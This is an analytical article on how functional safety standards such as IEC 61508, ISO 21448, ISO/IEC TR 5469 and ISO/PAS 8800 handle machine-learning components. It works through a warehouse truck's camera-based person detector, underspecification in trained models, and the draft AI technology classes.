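Under the full standard, developers work from the hazard to the finished parts in steps, checking each step against the one before. The hazard analysis for the blade guard requires the blade to stop within one second. The designer may allow 0.1 seconds for the switches and contactors and 0.9 seconds for the brake, then calculate the braking torque needed to stop the blade in 0.9 seconds. At each level, a reviewer can check whether parts that meet their own specifications will also meet the requirement above. Here they will,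 because the two times add up to one second. Tests go back up through the same levels, from the brake alone to the complete machine. Engineers draw this as a V, with the specifications on the left and the tests on the right.

The truck's first requirement is that it must not hit anyone. If it needs 2.3 metres to stop from full speed, it might have to brake for any person within 3 metres ahead, so the network's score must be above the threshold whenever the camera image shows such a person. Nobody can write the next specification, which would have to define those images in terms a programmer could use, so the developers instead choose a general-purpose network and fit its parameters to example images.

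*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, describes this as a gap in the refinement chain. The paper discusses ISO 26262, the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508. The requirements above the gap concern the hazard, while those below it concern learning software that could just as well be trained for an unrelated task. The paper points out that a tester can confirm that every neuron works as a neuron should without learning anything about the safety goal.

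Their argument, as later writers developed it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The full standard relies on a complete specification of the safety requirements, which developers refine step by step and verify at each step.
2. For some functions, such as recognising a person in any image, nobody can write a complete specification.
3. A set of training examples cannot take its place.
4. A developer can therefore do everything that the rules for complex systems ask for and still not know whether such a function is safe enough.

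### How complete must a specification be?

IEC 61508 does call for a complete specification. Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which covers software, lists the properties that software safety requirements should have, and the first is completeness with respect to the safety needs that the software must address. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, read current certification rules in general as calling for a complete specification, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, find the same assumption in aerospace.

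One could reply that no specification is ever complete. The guard's specification, for example, may overlook a thin hand that fits through the gap under the cover. IEC 61508 allows for such mistakes and counts specification errors among the causes of systematic failure. The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that the standard is useless without a perfect specification. But the argument still holds if the checks are only as good as the specification they start from, which is hard to dispute.

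Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much depends on it. They went through the software methods in ISO 26262 and judged which ones developers could still use if they had no specification, or if nobody could read the implementation, as with a neural network. A highly recommended method counted twice as much as a recommended one, and the results are averages over the four automotive integrity levels:

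| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The truck's network has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is missing, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain. These percentages rest on two researchers' judgement about an automotive standard, and the exact values matter less than the pattern. Testing depends mostly on the specification, because a tester needs to know the right answer.

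IEC 61508 also requires validation, in which engineers check the finished system against its safety requirements. For the guard, this consists almost entirely of lifting the cover and timing the blade. For the truck, it means testing a sample of encounters with people, and somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that the evidence must come from tests of the finished system, and that developers first have to define "adequate", on which ISO 26262 gave them no guidance.

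### What nobody can write down

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki suggest that functions that depend on perceiving the environment may be "inherently unspecifiable". A vehicle that moves among people has to recognise human categories, such as "pedestrian". They cite psychological evidence that rules can only partly define such categories, and that people also rely on examples.

Some cases are unclear in themselves, such as a shop-window dummy on a pallet or a life-size photograph on a box. The maker can settle these with a rule, for instance by requiring the truck to stop for both. The harder cases are people whom everyone would recognise as people but who look unusual on camera, for example because they are kneeling, carrying a carton that hides the head and chest, or lying on the floor after a fall. The maker could never list all such appearances.

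The requirement may still be complete at a higher level. Salay and colleagues accept that developers can state "identify pedestrians" in full and trace it to a hazard. Rueß and Burton go further and show how to derive what the perception component owes to the rest of the system:

for every x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

S is the set of safe situations, and wp(controller)(S), the weakest precondition, is the least that must be true of the perception component's output for the controller to keep the system in S. For the truck, this again means a score above the threshold whenever a person is within 3 metres ahead. The derivation is sound, but as Rueß and Burton note, x describes the environment, while the output belongs to the system's internal model of it. To check the formula for a given image, someone must already know whether the image shows a person. A rule that answered this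 correctly for every possible image would itself be a person detector, and the maker could use it instead of training one.

The word "inherently" is too strong, because nobody has proved that such a rule is impossible, and whether a function can be specified also depends on the sensor and the surroundings. If the truck has to stop for any solid object within 3 metres, the distance from a laser scanner is enough and the specification fits on one line. Restrictions on the workplace help too. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a component that finds workers with an infrared camera. It works only if body heat shows through the workers' clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. The second premise is therefore best read as a claim about a particular function, sensor and setting. Read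 that way, it is convincing for a camera that has to recognise any person in an ordinary warehouse.

### The wider version of the argument

Rueß and Burton extend the argument from perception to whole systems. They call a discrepancy between the intended and the specified functionality a semantic gap. Such gaps come from the complexity and unpredictability of the surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer to machines of decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. Many automated systems work in an open context, an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions.

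People can usually cope with incomplete instructions. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. People fill in the details on the way, but the developers of an autonomous system hand those decisions to a computer. According to the article, the objectives of such systems can be defined only partially or implicitly. The truck has a small version of this problem when somebody stands beside its lane with one foot over the line. A human driver would slow down and look at the person's face, but the truck's requirements mention only people in its path.

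Rueß and Burton also separate the difficulty of the task, which remains whatever method the developers use, from the difficulties of a particular technique. A deep network adds problems of its own, such as sensitivity to small changes in the image. Replacing it with a more predictable method would remove those problems but not the gap in the specification.

In 2022 they concluded that no adequate safety engineering framework existed for the coming generation of AI systems. Burton's later position leaves more room for existing methods. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify extensions to conventional safety assurance. They expect these, in combination, to "go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional systems, which implies that the conventional approach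 is still insufficient on its own.

### Why examples are not a specification

A specification covers cases nobody has tried. For example, the proof about the laser scanner's braking rule held for speeds and distances no engineer had tested. A training set defines the right answer only for the images in it, and even a million labelled images would be a tiny fraction of those the truck's camera could produce.

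Developers assume that the fitted model will generalise, meaning it will also give good answers between and beyond the examples. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the risk with a straight line that closely fits a set of samples from a sine curve. Between 0 and 0.5, the line y = x differs from y = sin x by no more than about 0.02. At x = 3, the line gives 3 while the sine is about 0.14, an error that no test within the sampled range would have revealed.

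A trained network's outputs may not match even its own training examples. Rueß and Burton note that training searches for parameters that give a small error and can stop at a mediocre solution. If the training set were the specification, such a network would fail verification on the training images alone.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers normally keep back some of their images and test the network on those. A good score on such held-out images is useful evidence, but it leaves a lot undecided. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The expected error of a model f is

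R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y the correct answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one, averaged over the kind of data that the training set came from. If many models have nearly the lowest R, a pipeline that looks only at R will return one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Suppose the truck's developers train two detectors on the same images and change only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. They test both on 10,000 held-out images of people, of whom 100 are crouching:

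| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed among 9,900 upright people | 45 | 10 |
| Missed among 100 crouching people | 5 | 40 |
| Missed in the whole test | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected misses in an aisle where half the people crouch | 2.7% | 20% |

The test gives no reason to prefer either detector, but in an aisle where people restock the lower shelves, B would miss about seven times as many people as A would.

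D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They held the data and the model design fixed, varied arbitrary choices such as the seed, and ran stress tests of behaviour that the usual score does not measure. Some tests compared subgroups, others used data from a different source, and others altered a single input to see whether the output changed. They found evidence of underspecification in every application.

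Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helps any model trained on such images predict the diagnosis, a second training run would probably produce the same defect. With underspecification, the defect varies from one run to the next, even if the data contain nothing misleading.

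Later work is more reassuring about average scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) reported that, on many datasets, models that scored higher on familiar data also scored higher on data from a new source, and the two scores were closely correlated. The correlation was weaker in some cases, such as tissue images from different hospitals. An average can also hide a weakness in one small group, as it does for Detector B.

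D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers test explicitly for the behaviour they need. They also found signs that steering a pipeline towards the right behaviour need not lower its ordinary score. But developers can't test for crouching people unless someone has thought of them. The third premise therefore still holds, and for a stronger reason than the small size of training sets. Even when developers have fixed the data, the model design and the test score, they have not determined what the detector will do.

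### A miss with nothing broken

A cold-store worker in a white hooded overall kneels in front of a stack of white cartons. As the truck approaches, the network's score stays below the threshold, so the truck does not brake.

The investigators find no fault in the processor. An independently written program calculates the same score from the same image, so the inference code is correct. The stored weights match their checksum. Training ran as planned, and the network met its target on the held-out images. The worker is in hospital even though every item that the developers specified meets its specification.

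How IEC 61508 classifies this event depends on which requirement the analyst starts from. If the requirement is to stop for people, the miss is a systematic failure, as it was with the hand in the grey glove. If the requirement is the one the software developers received, to reach a certain score on certain images, there was no failure. Spanfelner and colleagues likewise describe an implementation that is correct with respect to the example data but still has a systematic error with respect to the safety goal. Calling the miss a systematic failure is more sensible for the injured worker, but the developers cannot learn from it how to prevent the next miss. The standard's remedy for this kind of systematic failure is a better specification, which nobody can complete in this case.

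Automotive engineers call the shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. The shortfall is in the data specification if nobody thought of white overalls when collecting the images, and in the network's performance if the training set contained plenty of them but the network still misclassifies them as cartons.

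Conventional systems have functional insufficiencies too. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a court case about an airbag whose designers had defined an accident as an acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. The specification was complete and the system implemented it correctly, but a pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and caused the car to crash.

In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) recounts from the official investigation that the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its earlier prediction of her path each time the classification changed. The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision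 was unavoidable, but it did not brake, because the designers had suppressed braking in such cases to avoid the effects of false alarms. They relied on the operator, who was looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the most probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and the state's oversight of testing. The accident is therefore weak evidence about perception alone, but it shows how a design choice and a functional insufficiency can together contribute to an accident even when no part is broken.

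### The four areas of ISO 21448

Putzer and Wozniak (2020) write in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* that IEC 61508 deals with risks from malfunction and does not cover the intended performance. This is slightly too sweeping, since the guard's one-second limit is a performance requirement that engineers must meet. But the standard offers little help in finding out whether a sensor and its software are good enough for a task that nobody can specify.

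For road vehicles, ISO 21448 fills part of this gap. It appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, and its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It covers hazards that result from functional insufficiencies or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers divide the scenarios that a system may meet into four areas. The maker of a warehouse truck is outside the scope of ISO 21448 but could use the same scheme:

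| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An upright worker in a well-lit aisle, whom the detector finds reliably | A worker in a white overall in front of white cartons, after the accident |
| Unknown | A worker on crutches, if nobody considered the case but the detector would cope | The white overall before the accident, and whatever else the detector would miss |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the detector or restricting its use, for example by banning white overalls. To find unknown ones, they run trials and seek out difficult conditions. Rueß and Burton describe the aim as finding as many new unsafe scenarios as possible for a given level of effort. This is realistic, but when the search ends then depends partly on the budget, and nobody can see directly how large the remaining unknown area is.

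The scheme's main advantage over a classical specification is that it does not assume engineers know all relevant situations in advance. It does not replace the rules for software. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the draft covered performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, but set no requirements for software development. ISO/PAS 8800 has since addressed that subject for AI in road vehicles.

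### How far the objections reach

Some engineers would say that a partial specification can be enough. Salay and colleagues themselves recommend partial specifications. For example, if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, software can reject the detection of a taller one as false. Developers can build such properties into the training or check them afterwards.

The height rule, however, removes only false detections, so it would save the truck some unnecessary stops but would not help it find people it had missed. A partial specification supports a safety claim only if it covers the dangerous error, which here is missing a person. The rule "Stop for any solid object within 3 metres" does this because people are solid objects, and the camera then only has to improve on a safe minimum. Rueß and Burton describe a similar arrangement, in which a conventional monitor checks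 the AI component's proposed actions and a simpler safe channel takes over when necessary. They consider it suitable for only a small class of systems. A slow truck that can always stop belongs to that class, but a car on a motorway often does not, because an unnecessary emergency stop there is itself dangerous.

A requirement can also be statistical, such as "miss no more than one in 10,000 of the people who step into the truck's path in this warehouse". This is a proper requirement, and it weakens the second premise considerably. The developers no longer need a rule for each image, although they must define which people and conditions count. Adler and Klaes point out that the numerical targets in IEC 61508 do not apply to software faults, so the standard has no ready way to handle such a requirement. They also put the usual misclassification rate of data-driven models between one in ten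 and one in a thousand, whereas SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The comparison is rough, because a truck sees each person in many images and classification tasks vary, but it shows that such a requirement could be hard to meet even if it is easy to write.

The objection that conventional software has the same problem is correct. The airbag had no learned parameters, and a hand-written program for finding people in images would have no complete specification either. The argument is therefore about functions and gives no reason to ban machine learning in particular. Salay and colleagues even suggest that such functions may require machine learning, because the categories involved depend on examples.

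The airbag still differs from the truck. Its designers' rule was too simple, but they had it before they built anything, so they could have listed other events that cause high acceleration, such as potholes and kerbs, and compared them with the threshold. Spanfelner and colleagues add that the ambiguous region is usually small for such rules. The truck's developers have no rule to examine until training is over, and even then they have 25 million weights that nobody can interpret.

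### A third class that the standard does not have

IEC 61508 distinguishes only low-complexity systems from all others. An analyst might divide the others into complex systems and systems "beyond specification", but no clause sets requirements for the latter. An assessor could not reject the truck for being "beyond specification", but could object that its safety requirements specification is incomplete.

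Knowing how a system behaves under fault is separate from being able to specify its function, so the three classes also do not form a scale. Some early airbags used a mechanical sensor in which a hard deceleration moved a steel ball until it closed a contact. An engineer can list the ways such a sensor fails, and a simple circuit around it could be low-complexity. But the system would respond the same way to a crash and to a pothole that produced the same deceleration. Conversely, a programmable temperature controller is complex because it contains a microcontroller, although engineers can specify its function in a short table.

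"Complex" has another meaning in complexity science. Burton and colleagues call a system complex if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from knowing only the parts and their interactions. Traffic jams that form without any obstruction are an example of such behaviour. A relay installation that is too large to analyse is complex under IEC 61508 but need not be complex in this sense.

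The third class is still useful as long as people apply it to a function in a particular setting. The same truck no longer belongs to the class when the maker replaces "stop for people" with "stop for anything solid". It belongs again if the customer complains about stops for loose packaging film and asks for the camera back.

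## How do current and draft standards classify machine-learning components?

The technique tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mention "artificial intelligence" in only one entry, which is not about trained components such as a truck's detector. ISO and IEC have since introduced classes for AI technology, first in a technical report and then in drafts of the third edition. A component's class depends on whether adequate methods exist for developing and checking it, not on whether all its faults are known.

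### One line in the 2010 edition

Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508 rates techniques for designing the architecture of safety software. It makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and rates it as not recommended from SIL 2 upward.

Part 7 describes a program that monitors a running system, forecasts faults from trends, and corrects them or limits their effects. The description mentions rules that developers derive from the specification and check against it, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s better than a trained network. If the truck had two wheel-speed sensors and they disagreed, a conventional design would stop it. A fault-correcting program might infer from the motor current that the left sensor is wrong and keep the truck moving using the right-hand sensor. If that inference is mistaken, the truck keeps driving with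 an incorrect speed reading.

The truck's camera detector recognises people and does not diagnose or repair anything, so the entry does not cover it. Many readers still treat the entry as a general ban. It is the only place where the technique tables name AI, and people tend to quote it without the words "fault correction". According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, some international standards, which it does not name, explicitly forbid AI. IEC 61508 does not explicitly forbid it. Even for fault correction, a developer may use a technique that the standard does not recommend, after giving reasons in the safety planning and agreeing them with the assessor.

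Readers who see a ban in Table A.2 are right that IEC clearly distrusted behaviour that was not fixed in advance, because it gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself in service. A detector with frozen parameters does not behave like that. But even when Table A.2 is read correctly, the 2010 edition gives the detector's maker no method for assessing a trained component.

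### The three technology classes

ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI published TR 5469 in January 2024. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions.

The classification starts from the properties that a safety system needs in a given application, such as robustness or transparency. Engineers select them case by case, partly from existing standards such as IEC 61508. They then look for methods that can achieve these properties:

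- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not fully sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the required properties.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not sufficient, and engineers cannot identify additional methods that would close the gap.

ISO/IEC explains the difficulty in terms of models. A model of a known scientific relationship between inputs and output can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets the safety requirements. The truck's braking rule is an example, because stopping distance follows from speed and deceleration. No such law connects the pixels of an image to the presence of a person.

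For technology outside class I, ISO/IEC divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human experts, and producing outputs. Engineers choose properties and methods for each stage. In the first stage, the truck's developers might check that the images include people who crouch, kneel or carry boxes. In the second, they might train several networks with different random seeds and compare the results for each posture. In the third, they could limit what the truck may do when the detector is wrong.

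One of the methods is a failure modes and effects analysis of the training process, which works through the steps of development instead of the product's parts. A row might read:

| Step | What may go wrong | Effect on the detector | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images | The labeller overlooks people who are partly hidden | The network learns to ignore them | A second person labels the same images independently |

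Listing the failure modes of 25 million weights is impossible, so the analysis examines the steps of training, which are few and which people can describe. It finds only mistakes in those steps, so a network can still miss the worker in the white overall when every step went as planned.

### Usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level because the same technology poses different risks depending on where it is used. The warehouse examples below are not from TR 5469.

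| Level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The camera detector that stops the truck |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions about its function | A model that estimates brake wear and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | The training program that produced the rules for the relay circuit in the aisle |
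| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to design a warning display for staff |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A camera that slows the truck near people, before the laser scanner has to stop it |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A stock forecast on the same computer, which separation software keeps away from the safety program |

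The levels depend on how much the safety argument relies on the AI. ISO/IEC's example for level C is a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Suppose the laser scanner fails dangerously on one in 1,000 demands. Without the camera, it has to stop a truck for a person about once a year, which gives one accident in 1,000 years per truck. If the camera reduces those demands to one in ten years, the rate falls to one accident in 10,000 years.

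If the maker can accept one accident in 1,000 years, the camera is extra protection and stays in level C. If the limit is one in 5,000 years, the scanner is not enough by itself, so the camera becomes part of the safety function and belongs in level A1. Its hardware, software and position on the truck are the same in both cases.

AI can also raise the demand rate. A route planner that sends trucks past the canteen to save time might increase demands on the scanner from one a year to ten. The scanner would then operate in high demand mode, and its maker would have to meet a different kind of target. An engineer who treats the planner as part of logistics could easily overlook this.

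ISO/IEC puts the two axes together in a table, which amounts to the following:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing functional safety standards | Establish an appropriate set of requirements for the usage level, using additional methods | No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently |
| D | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI | No special requirements for the AI |

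At level D, existing standards still apply to the separation, since a fault in it could let the forecast interfere with the safety program. ISO/IEC presents the scheme as an example and compares the risks only qualitatively, so a maker cannot use it to find out how much testing a class II detector needs at SIL 2.

### A decision tree, a detector and a language model

ISO/IEC does not classify the warehouse truck or its parts, so the classifications in the next table are unofficial, and an assessor could disagree with them.

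| Component and use | Usage level | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree for the aisle, on a microcontroller | A1 | I | Engineers can read every rule, compare it with the specification and test every combination of signals |
| Camera detector as the truck's only protection, in an ordinary warehouse | A1 | III | Nobody can specify every appearance of a person, and no known combination of methods makes up for this |
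| Similar detector, on a site with fixed lighting and compulsory reflective clothing | A1 | II | The task is narrow enough for data checks and statistical tests to support a modest claim |
| Language model that decides from camera images when to stop | A1 | III | It adds an open-ended range of inputs and outputs to the detector's problems |
| Language model that drafts code for a safety controller | B1 | II | Engineers can verify the code without having to trust the model |

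The tree is the clearest case because its developers can treat it like any other short program, and the microcontroller does not make it harder to specify or test.

The camera detector appears twice because a class applies to a technology in a particular application. The required properties depend on what the component has to do and where, so nobody can classify "a neural network" without that information. ISO/IEC's definition of class II requires the additional methods to achieve the necessary properties, so useful techniques are not enough if a serious gap remains. Even the first detector therefore does not belong in class II, although some engineers would put it there because developers already use many additional methods for such networks.

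A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, and some also accept images. The truck's maker could restrict one to answering "stop" or "go". This would remove the open-ended outputs but would not move the model out of class III, because it would still have to recognise people in any image and would have far more parameters than the detector's 25 million.

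The same model is much easier to deal with as a drafting tool, because a person or another program can examine the code before anyone installs it. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 will help, with a new annex on confidence in offline support tools, which engineers use during development. IEC defines two ways of checking these tools' output. Direct verification depends on no other software tool, as when an engineer reads the generated code line by line, while indirect verification depends on one, such as a test program that runs the code. A maker who uses a language model for both the code and the tests should be careful, because the model may misunderstand the requirement the same way in both.

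### What the third edition changes

IEC circulated the committee drafts of the third edition for a vote in February 2025. The draft of Part 4 lists definitions of "software technology classes" among its additions, with "artificial intelligence" in brackets as an explanation. The classes correspond to those in TR 5469, but the new name narrows them to software algorithms. A relay circuit therefore has no class, even if a training program produced its logic.

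The drafts of Part 1 and Part 3 do not agree on what the standard covers:

| | Draft scope of Part 1 | Draft scope of Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | The standard applies | The standard applies |
| Class II | The standard applies together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Listed, with no condition |
| Class III | Only a note on the hardware that runs the software | Listed together with class II |
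| TS 22440 | A condition for class II | A source of further details, in a note |
| Definitions in Part 4 | 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 | 3.2.14 to 3.2.16 |

Under Part 1, the developer of a class I component can use IEC 61508 alone, and the developer of a class II component needs TS 22440 as well. For class III, IEC only notes that the safety integrity level (SIL) concept can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm. The truck's maker could therefore run a class III detector on a processor suitable for SIL 3 and accurately advertise "AI on SIL 3 hardware", but a buyer could not tell from that claim whether the truck stops for people.

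The sentence in Part 3 looks like it was left over from an edit. IEC writes that the document applies to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. Read literally, the sentence extends the software requirements to all three classes. The rule in Part 1 is more sensible. The literal reading of Part 3 would be odd, since class III is technology for which existing standards are insufficient, and class II developers could ignore TS 22440.

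The clause numbers also need correction. The last definition Part 1 refers to is 3.2.17, which the table of contents of the draft of Part 4 lists as direct verification, a term about software tools. Part 3's numbering is probably right. Such errors are normal in a committee draft, which is circulated partly so that national committees can find them. They would matter more in the final text, because a manufacturer with a class III product could quote the wording of Part 3 against an assessor who relied on Part 1.

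### The final vote

IEC registered the final text of Part 4 for approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. The catalogue entries do not give the result. Under the rules ISO and IEC share, a final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. After approval, the editors may correct only minor errors, so the wording is effectively settled before the vote begins.

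The summary of Part 1 in the final-vote record still mentions a clarification of AI in the scope. IEC adds that the requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to external guidance for the rest. IEC cites a clause for human factors and another for security, but none for AI. The third edition therefore refers developers of machine-learning components to other documents for the technical requirements. The summary does not give the exact scope for each class, so the disagreement between Parts 1 and 3 remains unresolved until IEC publishes the text or its voting report.

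IEC lists ten significant changes to Part 3, and none mentions AI. One is a separate annex with guidance on "data driven systems", which does not cover machine learning, although the name may suggest it. In IEC 61508 the phrase refers to systems that engineers adapt with application data, such as a railway controller that receives a table of the local tracks and signals. A person writes that table and can check it against a map, which is not true of a neural network's weights.

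The definition of low complexity will probably remain, since the 2025 drafts rely on it and IEC's list of changes to Part 4 does not mention it. Its wording may change slightly, because the list includes "various clarifications" of definitions. If the definition remains, Part 4 would contain both low complexity and the technology classes, with no rule that connects them.

TS 22440, which Part 1 makes a condition for class II, is less advanced. ISO and IEC planned three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples of application, and all three were still in preparation in 2025. In the most recent record, Part 3 of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (the same main title as TR 5469), was a committee draft, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. After that stage, a technical specification still needs a vote on its final draft.

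If IEC publishes the third edition before the requirements part of TS 22440 is ready, makers of class II components will have a standard that applies to their product only together with a document that is not yet published. They can use TR 5469 in the meantime, but it contains no requirements against which they could claim conformity. IEC has also proposed to leave the text of the third edition unchanged until 2028, so any early lessons from TS 22440 could not be added before then.

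### Known faults or adequate methods?

To decide whether a system is low-complexity, engineers need to know how its parts fail and what happens then. To assign a technology class, they need to know whether somebody has a method that is good enough. The answers often differ:

| System | Low-complexity? | Technology class in TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree wired in relays | Yes | I |
| The same tree on a microcontroller | No | I |
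| Railway installation with thousands of relays | No | None, because it contains no AI |
| Camera detector as the truck's only protection | No | III |

These classes, too, are not ISO/IEC's own. An AI component in a low-complexity system will nearly always be in class I, because existing standards can be applied to anything that engineers can analyse so completely. But a class I component is not necessarily part of a low-complexity system, as the tree on the microcontroller shows.

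A product's class can change even if nobody changes the product and its faults therefore stay the same. If a function had required proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, the networks would have been in class III for that function until tools such as Reluplex appeared. They could then have moved to class II with their weights unchanged.

The boundary between classes I and II can move too, because ISO/IEC defines class I by existing international standards. If ISO and IEC turn TS 22440 into a full international standard, some class II technology will move into class I without becoming any easier to understand. A certificate that gives a technology class should therefore also give a date and the methods that the assessor accepted.

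The low-complexity test is easier to enforce than the test for class II, because an assessor can refute a claim of low complexity by pointing to one plausible failure mode that the developer left out. A claim to class II is harder to refute because it depends on whether the additional methods are good enough, and ISO/IEC sets no threshold. For example, Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe have proposed counting a model's wrong answers against the allowance for random failures, which some assessors may accept and others reject. Developers also have an interest in finding that adequate methods exist.

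The classes are more useful than the low-complexity test for deciding what to do next. The truck's maker learns from the test only that the full standard applies. To assign a class, the maker has to write down the properties the detector needs and match each with a method. If a property has no matching method, the maker has to restrict the site, add a scanner or stop using the camera as a safety device.

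### How road vehicle standards sort AI errors

Carmakers have taken a different approach in ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification that ISO published in December 2024. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements. An engineer therefore classifies what went wrong without first having to classify the technology.

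These categories fit the warehouse truck's problems well, although it is not a road vehicle. A flipped bit in a stored weight is a random hardware error, a bug in the inference code is a systematic error, and the failure to detect the worker in the white overall is an output insufficiency. Engineers can handle most errors of the first two kinds with the methods of ISO 26262, but output insufficiencies require the search for unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 introduced.

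*ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026), a trade article, says developers have to define the conditions in which the AI element may operate and show that the vehicle respects them while driving. They also have to document where the training data came from and give evidence of safe behaviour over a representative range of real conditions. A network with frozen parameters on a fault-free processor always produces the same output for the same input, although the article claims that machine learning breaks this assumption. The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which images the network will get wrong.

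The three error categories are harder to separate in real investigations. If labellers overlooked half the crouching people in the training images, the resulting misses are output insufficiencies, but they also have a systematic cause that a better process would have prevented. A developer should probably record both the insufficiency and its cause, since correcting the labels will not reveal what else the network misses.

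### Ladkin's objection and an aircraft that learned in flight

All of these schemes work best for a component that is trained and tested before it is delivered. TR 5469 describes AI in these terms: an algorithm produces a model from data, and a computer then executes the model. Peter Ladkin objected in 2024 that this description does not fit adaptive flight control. An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters while the aircraft flies, so there is never a finished model to examine.

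NASA flew such a controller in the 2000s on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. The purpose was to help a pilot keep control after damage or a failure. In its simplest form, a controller of this type works as follows:

u = u₀ + w·φ(x)

dw/dt = −γ·e·φ(x)

Here u is the command to the control surfaces, u₀ the command from the ordinary controller, and x the measured state of the aircraft. The function φ is fixed in advance, and w is the adaptive weight. The error e is the difference between how the aircraft responds and how it should respond, and γ sets the speed of learning. While the aircraft responds as it should, e is zero and w stays the same. If a tail surface jams, so that pulling the stick also makes the aircraft roll, e is no longer zero and w changes until the additional command cancels the unwanted roll. NASA's network had many weights and an extra term to stop them from growing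 without limit.

The engineers tested it by freezing one of the aircraft's two stabilators, the movable surfaces of the horizontal tail, in flight. In 2007 John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported that the network's adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. It also created a new hazard, a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. Because the oscillation also involved the pilot, examining the network's weights at any one moment would not have been enough to predict it.

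ISO/IEC TR 5469 itself partly answers Ladkin's objection. It warns that if a model keeps changing in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers have verified, which weakens the evidence for its safety. It also has a clause on learning from the environment. Its definition of an AI model covers any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, a process or data, and one could argue that the NF-15B's weights represent the effects of the damage.

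The argument from the definition is weak. ISO/IEC defines "AI model" by reusing the general definition of "model" from its AI vocabulary, which is broad enough to include a street map. The weights in the NASA controller are also better understood as a correction than as a description of the aircraft. The controller changes them to reduce an error, whatever its cause, and they need not match any of the aircraft's physical properties.

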